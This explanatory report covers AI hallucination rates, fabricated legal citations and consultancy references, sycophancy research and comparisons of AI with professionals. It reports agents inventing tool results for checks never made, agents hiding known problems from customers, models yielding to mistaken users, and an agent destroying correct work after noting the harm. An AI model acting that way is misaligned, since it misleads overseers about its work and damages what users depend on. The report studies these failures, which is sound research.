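Published hallucination rates differ enormously, mostly because the tests count different things. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, now several releases old, on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, with another model checking the answers. Aigazine reports both the share of individual claims that were false and the share of responses with at least one major error. We should expect a large gap between these two figures, because a response that makes seven claims, each with a 0.8% chance of being false, has about a 5.5% chance of containing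 a false one. CCStartup (2026) gives the share of responses with incorrect information, with and without web search.

AA-Omniscience, a test from the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis (2025), measures what models can recall, using 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, instead of abstaining, out of all those it did not get right. *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?* (karozieminski) reports the rates for leading models in spring 2026.

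Anthropic tests models for what it calls input hallucination by giving them prompts that call for a tool they do not have or refer to an attachment that is not there. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarises the results for Claude Mythos Preview and two earlier models.

| What the test counts | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| False claims among all claims | GPT-5.2 | 0.8% |
| Responses with an error, with web search | GPT-5.2 | 5.8% |
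| Responses with an error, without web search | GPT-5.2 | 10.9% |
| Hallucinated replies when a tool is missing | Claude Mythos Preview | 15.2% |
| Hallucinated replies when a tool is missing | Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.0% |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 50% |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | GPT-5.5 | 86% |

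The 86% covers only the questions that GPT-5.5 did not answer correctly, so it is not the model's overall error rate. GPT-5.5 abstained on 14% of those questions, while Claude Opus 4.7 abstained on 64% of the questions it did not answer correctly. Both developers face the same public tests, so a gap this wide suggests that scoring is only part of the explanation and that developers can choose to train a model to abstain.

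Artificial Analysis also publishes an index for models from the second half of 2026. It adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining, which is how Kalai and colleagues' scheme scores answers at a 50% threshold. In a table from autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54 out of 100, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%.

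These figures show roughly how often the models abstained. Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of questions and scored 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22% and abstained on about 10%. Its hallucination rate, as the test defines it, was therefore around 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon came first by guessing less, although it was not among the three most accurate entries, the third of which was right on 66% of questions. To score 54 with no more than 66% right, it must have been wrong on at most about 12% and abstained on at least about 22%.

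Small differences on this index mean little, since Fable 5.1 itself scored 43 in Artificial Analysis's September table. A low hallucination rate can also mislead on its own. The lowest in that table, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that abstained on almost every question it could not answer. An agent that held 99% of illegible invoices would be safe, but if it also held most of the legible ones, the office would still need the clerk to process them.

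Developers' own reports agree with the index. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. Customers can expect fewer errors with search turned on than in a test of recall, though the best direct comparison, the fall from 10.9% to 5.8%, comes from the older GPT-5.2.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers' filings offer the best public record of hallucinations in finished work, because a judge or an opponent may look up every case that a lawyer cites. A citation has a fixed format, with party names, a volume number, a court and a year. The French researcher Damien Charlotin told AFP that a model can easily follow this template and produce a fake (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, The Straits Times, 2026). In the theory above, the format is a regular pattern that a model can learn, like spelling,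 while the details of a real case are arbitrary facts, like a birthday.

*Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, made the problem famous. Two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up, according to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers supplied copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

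*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had found 2,334 such cases worldwide by late November 2026. He logged 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and says there are not that many cases, all things considered. If recent decisions take time to reach him, the real fall may be smaller.

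The database counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed. It also gives no error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI.

Most of the people caught were not lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 entries from the United States, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The database does not identify the tool in four in five of the lawyers' entries. Among the rest, ChatGPT was the most common, with about 57 mentions, but roughly 30 to 40 entries named a product sold to lawyers. In October 2026 an appeals court also took a Mississippi case away from a federal judge after a clerk in his office used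 an AI tool on an order, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). The order contained an invented decision, invented extracts from a law and statements by people who did not exist.

A nonexistent case is the easiest of these errors to expose, since anyone can search for it. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites the company LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors. Invented cases made up 53%. In another 26% the case was real but the filing misdescribed it, and in 20% the filing attributed statements to a judge that the judge had not made. To find the last two kinds of error, someone has to read the decision.

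One filing can contain all of these. *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years over submissions she had drafted with AI. Some of the cases she cited did not exist. She also cited invented paragraphs of real judgments, and real judgments that plainly contradicted her argument. The court thought that even a quick look at its database would have exposed many of the errors.

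The harm varies widely. Charlotin notes that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, the defendant lost the case outright because its lawyer kept filing invented citations. According to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases in one of the lawyer's briefs did not exist, although he had put it through three rounds of AI review.

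### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a review of the computer system that penalises Australian welfare recipients. The government paid 440,000 Australian dollars for it. *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, an Associated Press story in Castanet, says that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors in the review. The first he noticed was a book attributed to a law professor he knew of. He had never heard of the book, and its subject was outside her field. The review also attributed a made-up quotation from a court case to a federal judge.

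Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee for the government report. In the corrected version, it disclosed that the team had used tools based on GPT-4o, and it cut the reference list from 141 works to 127, according to Jacobs in *Deloitte admits AI hallucinated quotes in government report, offers partial refund*. Deloitte did not answer when the Associated Press asked whether AI had produced the errors, so the evidence that it did is the disclosure and the errors' close resemblance to hallucinations.

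The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. If so, the invented references did little direct damage. Rudge was more worried about the judge's quotation, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department obeyed the law, and this error misstated the law to the people relying on it. Both errors look the same to a reader who knows neither the professor nor the case.

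A second Deloitte report, on merging universities in Western Australia, also had invented references and totals that did not add up. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, says the report gave the total of $514 million and $145 million in costs as $399 million instead of $659 million. In another scenario, it gave the total of $396 million and $116 million as $823 million instead of $512 million. Deloitte had disclosed using AI for research, summaries and proofreading. Nobody has established that AI changed the totals, and a person could have made the same errors by updating one spreadsheet cell and forgetting another. The state suspended Deloitte from most government work for three months, according to HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*.

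### Steps that never happened

An agent can also hallucinate about its own work. When a tool was missing, Anthropic's models before Claude Mythos Preview often wrote out both a request to it and a made-up result. Mythos Preview more often said that it lacked the tool and suggested an alternative. In an accounts office, the old behaviour would produce a note that the agent had checked the delivery record, when it had never had access to one. This is harder to spot than an invented order number, which can be looked up, because a reviewer would need the log of the software's actual requests to see that the check never happened.

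The same thing can happen with corrections. A Louisiana lawyer's clerk found invented quotations in a draft he had written with Claude. He asked Claude to fix them and filed the result unread, according to The Straits Times. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the decisions or misrepresented.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, gave 3,414 questions on Chinese law to 18 agent set-ups that could use legal search tools, including some built on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A language model then read every step of each agent's work, along with a checklist that legal experts had verified, and looked for 27 kinds of fault. These include legal errors, such as an invented statute or a wrong deadline, and process errors, such as misreading a search result.

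The best set-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro in a framework where the agent alternates between reasoning and using a tool, still had at least one fault in 89% of runs. This is not an error rate for everyday legal work, because the researchers kept a multiple-choice or similar question only if six other models had failed it in all four attempts. They also use "hallucination" broadly, to include faults that a tired lawyer might make, such as overlooking an exception to a rule.

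On questions with a fixed solution, an average of 68% of the agents' correct answers came with at least one legal error along the way. This share ranged from 61% to 78% across models and frameworks. Process errors varied far more, appearing in as few as 8% of correct answers from GPT-5.4 and in 85% of those from a small Qwen model in a framework designed for legal work. Better set-ups seem to reduce process errors without reducing legal errors much.

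A company that checked only whether its invoice agent approved the right payments would miss errors like these. For example, the agent might accept a price because it misread a discount clause, and the price might happen to be right. The agent may then apply the same misreading to the next invoice and lose the company money.

Faults in LexAgentHallu also tended to occur together. Wrong deadlines appeared with wrong routes of appeal 2.8 times as often as they would by chance. Confusion about which legal source outranks another appeared with confusion between schools of legal opinion seven times as often as it would by chance. A reviewer who finds one such fault therefore has good reason to read the rest more closely.

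### What lawyers got wrong before AI

People also make things up when they do not know the answer. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff on exams, where the scoring is of the same kind. A model's whole training resembles an exam, but the researchers add that people learn to admit uncertainty outside school, where inventing a birthday soon leads to embarrassment.

Eugene Volokh, a law professor who follows these cases, says in the Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026) that before AI, lawyers sometimes got a citation slightly wrong, misquoted a case or mischaracterised it, but citing a case that did not exist was basically unheard of. By his account, the invented cases that make up 53% of the errors in LawDistrict's analysis are a new kind of error, while much of the rest are errors that lawyers used to make themselves and that AI now causes.

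People in research and consulting also cited carelessly before they used AI. Rudge complained that Deloitte had cited his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy" without reading it. A person who does this normally cites a work that exists, whereas a language model can invent a suitable title for any claim.

None of this shows whether lawyers who use AI make more citation errors overall than lawyers who don't. Charlotin's database records only cases that involve AI, so it provides no error rate for lawyers who work without it. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes AI's legal mistakes as ranging from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client, but lawyers working alone make bad arguments too. A fair comparison would check every citation in a random sample of filings from before and after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, including citations that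 no judge questioned.

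## Why do AI systems agree with mistaken users, and what does it do to the work?

An agent can invent an order number on its own, but sycophancy requires a mistaken person, like the manager who persuaded the agent to approve 9,800 for an invoice whose lines added up to 9,400. Researchers attribute sycophancy partly to training on human ratings. In 2026, several groups measured its effect on finished work.

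### How training can turn a slight preference into a habit

Most accounts start from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, who looked at what human ratings reward. Training on ratings works in three steps:

1. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score.
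3. The developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

If people pick agreeable answers slightly more often than equally good answers that contradict them, the reward model will learn to score agreement higher, even though nobody asks for agreement at any step.

Sharma and colleagues analyzed a set of comparisons that Anthropic had used to train models to be helpful. They described each pair of answers by 23 features and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had preferred. The model was right 71.3% of the time on comparisons it had not seen, about as often as a large preference model trained on the same data. All else equal, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs.

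Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a small preference can grow. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.) A common reward model assumes that answer A beats answer B with probability:

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here *r* is an answer's score. Suppose that when users are wrong, people prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them 55% of the time. The reward model will then score agreement higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training ideally changes the probability of each answer as follows:

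new probability = old probability × e^(βr) / Z

*β* measures how hard the training pushes for high scores, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. A gap of 0.2 therefore multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.2β). The table shows this for two models that agreed with the mistaken user 30% and 1% of the time before this training. It assumes that all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers get another.

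| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 7% |

A preference of 55 to 45 can thus produce a model that agrees with falsehoods three times out of four. The second row shows why this is not inevitable. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in agreement depends on *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting probability of agreement, so the change is small if the model rarely agrees with falsehoods to begin with, even when the user believes them.

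Some developers instead have the model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Even a tiny scoring advantage for agreement can then make agreement much more common. If 30% of answers agree with the user and those answers always score slightly higher than the rest, the highest-scoring of four answers will agree with the user 76% of the time, since 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76.

Real scores vary more than this. Under gentle training, agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average. Under stronger training, the top scores matter most, so a few agreeable answers with very high scores can increase agreement even if corrections score better on average. Shapira and colleagues found that score gaps in favour of agreement were common and changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried.

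The proposed fix is to subtract a penalty from the score of agreeing answers, just large enough to stop agreement from rising. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 would hold agreement at its starting level of 30%, so any sycophancy the model had before this stage would remain.

### Agreement that was already there

Models may already be quite sycophantic before developers train them on preference ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. Before preference training, developers usually train a model on example prompts with good replies, which is called instruction tuning. After instruction tuning, all three models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four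 of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

In one test, the researchers disputed the models' correct answers to questions about mathematics and medicine. SmolLM3's score for giving up correct answers fell from 53.4% after instruction tuning to 42.6% in the finished model, while OLMo 3's rose from 60.5% to 67.9%. The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity associated with agreement and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. For every model, the four datasets that activated it most strongly came from instruction tuning. The researchers call this result suggestive because it does not prove that those datasets caused the behaviour.

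Human raters also don't always prefer agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but there were many ties, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

These findings are compatible with the mathematics, which predicts amplification only where the scores favour agreement with a mistaken user. They suggest that developers need to look at their example replies as well as their ratings. However, the three models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the study does not cover a commercial product trained on its own customers' approval.

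### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that on 25 April the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that ChatGPT's memory feature made the effect stronger, and that OpenAI had no test for excessive agreeableness.

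According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had noticed that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had told them to concentrate on tone and style. Trials with some users went well, which persuaded OpenAI to launch the update. User approval had therefore helped to cause the problem and then helped to get the update released. Tests that reward guessing have a similar effect on hallucination, because they make it look like progress.

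### Users' ratings of an accurate assistant

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether users rate an assistant more highly when it agrees with them. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions. The "objective" version was to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. Two others were to be mildly or strongly agreeable, and the baseline had no special instructions. The researchers then had a simulated user repeatedly argue for wrong answers to factual questions:

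| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Accuracy on a general test without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 53.0% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 54.3% |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | 53.6% |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | 53.6% |

The last column comes from a different, harder test and shows that the instructions hardly changed the model's performance when nobody pressured it.

In a separate experiment, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. The objective version also scored lowest for respect. The agreeable versions did no better than the baseline, perhaps because the baseline was already quite agreeable.

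The researchers measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so the participants were not choosing wrong answers over right ones. The objective version may also have seemed colder, which could explain some of the difference in approval. In another study, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the versions, and there was no detectable difference in the quality of the final emails. But a company that chose its invoice agent by manager satisfaction might well reject the version most likely to tell managers that a total was wrong.

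### What a flip rate hides

Researchers usually measure sycophancy by asking a model a question, disputing its correct answer and asking again. The share of correct answers the model drops is often called its flip rate. In an accounts office, the flip rate would be the share of correctly held invoices that an agent releases when the manager objects.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, argue that a flip rate, which is how often a model changes its answer, combines different behaviours. They ran about 760,000 short exchanges with eleven models. In each exchange, the model answered a question, the user added a line, and the model was asked to answer again. They repeated the exchanges without the user's line, because models sometimes change an answer just because someone asks again. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to about a quarter of the time on long arithmetic problems. The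 effect of a line is the flip rate with it minus the flip rate without it.

On 240 moral questions, the wording of the user's objection affected which models changed their answers. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, the rate at which GPT-5 mini changed its answer rose by 38.1 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points after a mild challenge that gave no opinion. Haiku 4.5's rate rose by 13.1 points after the stated opinion and 21.7 after the mild challenge. Across models, rankings on the two kinds of objection had a correlation of about zero. A manager who writes "I think this total is fine" may therefore get a different result from one who writes "Are you sure?"

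Moral questions have no agreed answers, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic, where they could tell whether a model that changed its answer was correcting a mistake or just giving in. When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and it gave up wrong answers far more readily than right ones. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing its work, and when the user stated the opposite opinion, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Asking the agent to think again would therefore improve the accounts with Sonnet and damage them with Haiku, and a high flip rate would not show which was happening.

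Some flips also have less to do with deference than with doubt. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models each multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times to see how much their answers varied. They measured the variation by its entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here *p* is the share of answers that chose a given option. *H* is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits evenly between two. The researchers then suggested a new, wrong option and let the model keep its answer or switch. On business questions, GPT-5.4 switched 13.9% of the time when *H* was 0 and 29.9% of the time when *H* was above 0. The researchers count only the switches at *H* = 0 as pure sycophancy.

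This distinction affects the choice of remedy. An agent that is uncertain about a price may need the current price list, whereas one that abandons a price it otherwise gives every time needs different training or firmer instructions. But uncertainty does not explain most of the problem. On questions about medical diagnosis, the models switched answers 31.3% of the time on average, and 29.0% of the time when their answers had been completely consistent. Consistency is also an imperfect sign of knowledge, because a model can give the same wrong answer a hundred times.

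An AI system that gives in to a mistaken user once may be more likely to do so again. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly available models on series of related questions in which users suggested wrong answers. The models gave in 25% of the time if they had done so on the previous question, and 11% of the time if they had not. The effect faded when the questions jumped between topics. Starting a new conversation for each disputed invoice might therefore help, though the study did not test that.

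An AI checker can lose much of its benefit even if it gives in to mistaken users only some of the time. Suppose an agent stops 95% of faulty invoices on its own, but releases 30% of those it has stopped if the manager wrongly vouches for them. It will let through about a third of the faulty invoices that the manager vouches for (5% + 95% × 30% = 33.5%).

### A wrong suggestion in the instructions

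Agents are better equipped than chatbots to catch bad advice because they can open the files and check. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested how well agents use this ability. The name refers to people who ask for help with their attempted solution (X) instead of their real problem (Y), such as a driver who asks how to fit a louder stereo to drown out a rattling engine.

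The researchers took six existing benchmarks and added a plausible but wrong suggestion to each task, usually a sentence or two starting with something like "I think the issue is in…". The task itself and the way of scoring it stayed the same, so the agent could ignore the suggestion and still succeed. If *S* is the usual score and *S*_xy the score with the bad advice, the relative change is:

Δ = (*S*_xy − *S*) / *S*

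The table gives results for four of the benchmarks. Terminal-Bench consists of tasks done by typing commands on a computer, τ²-bench simulates customer service, and the two versions of SWE-bench involve fixing software.

| Model | Terminal-Bench | τ²-bench | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.4 → 36.0 (−46.7%) | 88.8 → 65.8 (−25.9%) | 77.2 → 68.8 (−10.9%) | 53.8 → 37.2 (−30.8%) |
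| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68.5 → 44.9 (−34.4%) | 85.6 → 53.8 (−37.2%) | 78.0 → 70.8 (−9.2%) | 53.8 → 42.8 (−20.3%) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.4 → 53.9 (−20.0%) | 91.4 → 67.2 (−26.5%) | 79.8 → 71.4 (−10.5%) | 61.5 → 63.0 (+2.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.9 → 61.7 (−9.1%) | 89.2 → 79.2 (−11.2%) | 90.0 → 75.5 (−16.1%) | 71.0 → 59.5 (−16.2%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.5 → 58.0 (−24.2%) | 89.1 → 68.8 (−22.7%) | 80.5 → 64.0 (−20.5%) | 57.5 → 48.0 (−16.5%) |

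Scores fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 scored almost the same on Terminal-Bench without the suggestions, but with them Gemini lost nearly half its score and Opus lost less than a tenth. A buyer comparing ordinary benchmark scores would not have seen this difference. On SWE-bench Verified, however, the Gemini models lost less than Opus. The only gain was 1.5 points, by Gemini 3.7 Flash on SWE-bench Pro. The researchers think the suggestions led it to explore, but a change that small could also be chance.

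In the customer service tasks, the agents often noticed the problem but did not mention it. The three Gemini models identified the mistaken belief or the relevant policy in their working notes in about 92% of conversations. In 23% to 34% of those cases, depending on the model, the agent never told the customer. In one conversation, the agent correctly explained that it could not refund a flight that had already taken place. The customer asked whether it was calling him a liar and demanded a supervisor, and the agent transferred him even though it had written in its notes that the policy was clear.

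Agents that followed a wrong suggestion most often accepted it as fact without examining it. External checks helped some of them recover. In one experiment, researchers told agents always to follow the wrong advice on SWE-bench Verified, but the agents still solved 50% to 61% of the tasks because they could run the software's tests and see that the advice had failed. An invoice agent can make a similar check if it can look up the purchase order, but no test will fail when it approves an undeserved refund.

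A general warning about misleading suggestions helped unevenly. It reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss on Terminal-Bench from 47% to 18%, but its loss on SWE-bench Verified stayed at 11%. Naming the exact suggestion to ignore worked much better, but a company can only do that if it already knows which suggestion is wrong.

These losses were measured with advice that was always wrong, whereas real managers are often right. Most of the suggestions came from language models that had seen the correct solution and been told to mislead. If one task in 20 came with a misleading suggestion that cut success by 25%, the overall success rate would fall by a little over 1%. Comparisons between models are also imperfect. On Terminal-Bench, for example, each Gemini model wrote the misleading suggestions it received, while Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote those for Opus and GPT-5.5.

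### Correct work that gets the blame

Mistaken feedback can also arrive after the work is finished. Suppose an agent has paid a supplier correctly, and a manager then writes that the payment left the supplier's account short. Only the supplier's records could show that she is wrong. If the agent changes the payment to fix the supposed error, it makes a correct payment incorrect.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, built a benchmark called CAVE-Bench from 365 situations in which an agent has just completed correct work or taken it over from someone else. A message or document then blames that work for a fault, without saying what to change. The researchers partly have attackers in mind, but a colleague who has misread a report could make the same accusation.

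The researchers designed the tasks so that the agent could not establish whether the work was right. Its files contain reasons to think so, but the fact that would prove it is in a system the agent cannot reach. The agent should therefore leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. Many real complaints are easier to check, so the results do not show how often agents spoil good work in ordinary use.

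The researchers measured the damage by running a fixed set of later events on the system as the agent left it and counting the share that failed. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol noted that there was no replacement and that removing the certificate's link to the site would disable secure connections. It removed the link anyway, which makes all 60 test connections fail.

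The researchers tested 14 models in Claude Code, a program that lets a model work with files and run commands. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work in 12.5% of runs, the lowest rate of the 14. The rate was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5, 27.3% for Grok 4.5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. MiniMax-M2.7 had the highest, at 60.06%.

Weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then made the damaging change. Stronger models did less damage, but when they did, they had often already cited evidence that the work was correct. This happened in 11.5% of Opus 5's runs, which was more than half of the runs in which it did damage. On Huang and Zhang's moral questions, the same model had hardly changed its answers under pressure. The tests differ in many ways, but a company should not assume that an agent that keeps its position in conversation will leave correct work alone.

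Accusations from someone in authority did more damage than any other kind of pressure. Grok 4.5 damaged work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode, a similar program. Agents defending work they had just finished were slightly less likely to use the available evidence than agents defending work they had inherited.

### Rules and gates

Mao and colleagues tried three protections on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3:

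- **Evidence rule.** The instructions tell the agent not to undo verified work unless there is new evidence in its files that it can check.
- **Gate on irreversible actions.** The surrounding software blocks deletions and similar steps until the agent cites such evidence or the user confirms a second time.
- **Gate with a warning signal.** The software applies the same block only when the recent exchange looks like a false confession or a failure to use the evidence.

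| Protection | Runs with damage | Average share of later events that failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 34.4% |
| Evidence rule | 13.2% | 11.4% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 11.9% | 9.6% |
| Gate with a warning signal | 10.8% | 8.9% |

The gate with a warning signal reduced the measured harm by 74%. The evidence rule, which is only a paragraph of text, reduced it by about two-thirds.

In an office the gates might work less well, because a manager who is sure she is right will confirm a second time. The benchmark also contained only false accusations, so the experiment does not show how often these protections would delay a repair that was needed, and an agent that refused every correction would be as much trouble as one that accepted them all.

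### Captains and first officers

People deferred to mistaken superiors long before they had AI systems. Aviation has unusually good records of this because investigators reconstruct what each pilot did before an accident. *Errors made by captains and first officers in accident flights* (1994), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, examines 37 accidents in which flight crews made errors and identifies 70 failures to monitor or challenge another pilot's error. In 19 of the accidents, such a failure came after the last error that caused the accident, when a challenge might still have prevented it. In one of these, the captain descended below the minimum altitude and the first officer did not object.

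GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes another case, a 1994 crash in Charlotte, North Carolina, that killed 37 people. Just before the crash, the captain gave an incorrect order and the first officer did not question it. Airlines teach crews to speak up in such situations as part of a method called crew resource management. GAO found that pilots had contributed to about 30% of accidents at major airlines from 1983 to 1995. In at least a third of those, the crew had not applied the method correctly. Training people to object therefore seems to have limits, like the warnings in XYEval.

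The first officer stayed silent, like the customer service agents that recorded a problem in their notes but never raised it. The accident records cannot show whether people or AI systems defer more, because they leave out flights on which a first officer spoke up and the captain corrected the mistake. XYEval and CAVE-Bench did not test human workers on the same tasks. A fair comparison would give clerks and AI agents the same invoices with the same wrong instructions from a manager.

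### One system for every manager

Replacing many clerks with one AI system would change the pattern of errors, even if the system were no more deferential than the average clerk. Suppose the head office of a company with 50 branches wrongly announces that a supplier's surcharge is valid. Ten of the branch clerks pay it without question, but the other 40 hold the invoice and ask about it, so head office soon discovers its mistake. If all 50 branches instead use agents built on the same model, most of the agents may accept the announcement, and head office could hear far fewer objections.

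The agent's errors would then also be correlated with the manager's. An agent that approves a total because the manager vouched for it adds nothing to her judgement, although the record will contain two checks. She may also become overconfident. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, people's confidence in their opinions fell after 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and only 3.6% with the baseline, although that difference was statistically less certain.

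A shared AI system also lets managers learn how to persuade it. A manager who deals with a different clerk each time cannot rely on the same wording, but Huang and Zhang's results suggest that each model is more sensitive to some kinds of objection than to others. Staff could discover a phrase that gets invoices approved and pass it on without intending to cheat.

Changes to the model spread just as quickly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o episode and acknowledges that a single default personality could not suit them all. The same reach made the problem easier to reverse, because OpenAI could withdraw the update faster than any airline could retrain all its first officers. The withdrawal took about a day once the company decided on it, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's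 sycophancy*.

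## Does AI make fewer or milder errors than people on the same tasks?

Driverless cars and breast screening are easier to judge than most office work, because a crash or a later cancer shows that something went wrong. For reports, spreadsheets and code, researchers have to give people and AI systems the same tasks and decide how to score the results. When experts compare the results, they often prefer the work of recent language models to that of experienced professionals. The models look much worse when researchers measure the size of the models' errors or have them edit the same document many times.

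### Blind comparisons with professionals

The main evidence that AI has caught up with people comes from OpenAI. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested language models on work from 44 occupations, including accountants, lawyers, nurses and shipping clerks. People with an average of 14 years' experience created the 1,320 tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

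For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the human's work with a model's, without labels, and judged the model's better, equal or worse. The researchers ran every model three times on each task, and three experts graded each result. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' poster on *GDPval* (2026), for the machine learning conference ICLR, puts the top model at roughly 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives scores for later models:

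| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

Developers have released stronger models since, but their results are harder to compare with people's. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results on dozens of tests, but not on GDPval. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs a separate version, GDPval-AA, on which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored about the same. According to LLM Stats' *GDPval-AA*, this version ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. These scores compare models with each other and don't measure how often a model beats a professional.

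### What a win means

Counting ties in the models' favor slightly raises their scores. Suppose a model and a professional are equally good, and graders call 10% of the pairs a tie. Each side wins 45%, so the model's share of wins or ties is 55%. A model can therefore score just above 50% while losing more often than it wins. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, shows wins alone by default and offers wins plus ties as an option. Ties make little difference to the conclusion about GPT-5.5, since graders preferred the professional's work in only 15.1% of comparisons.

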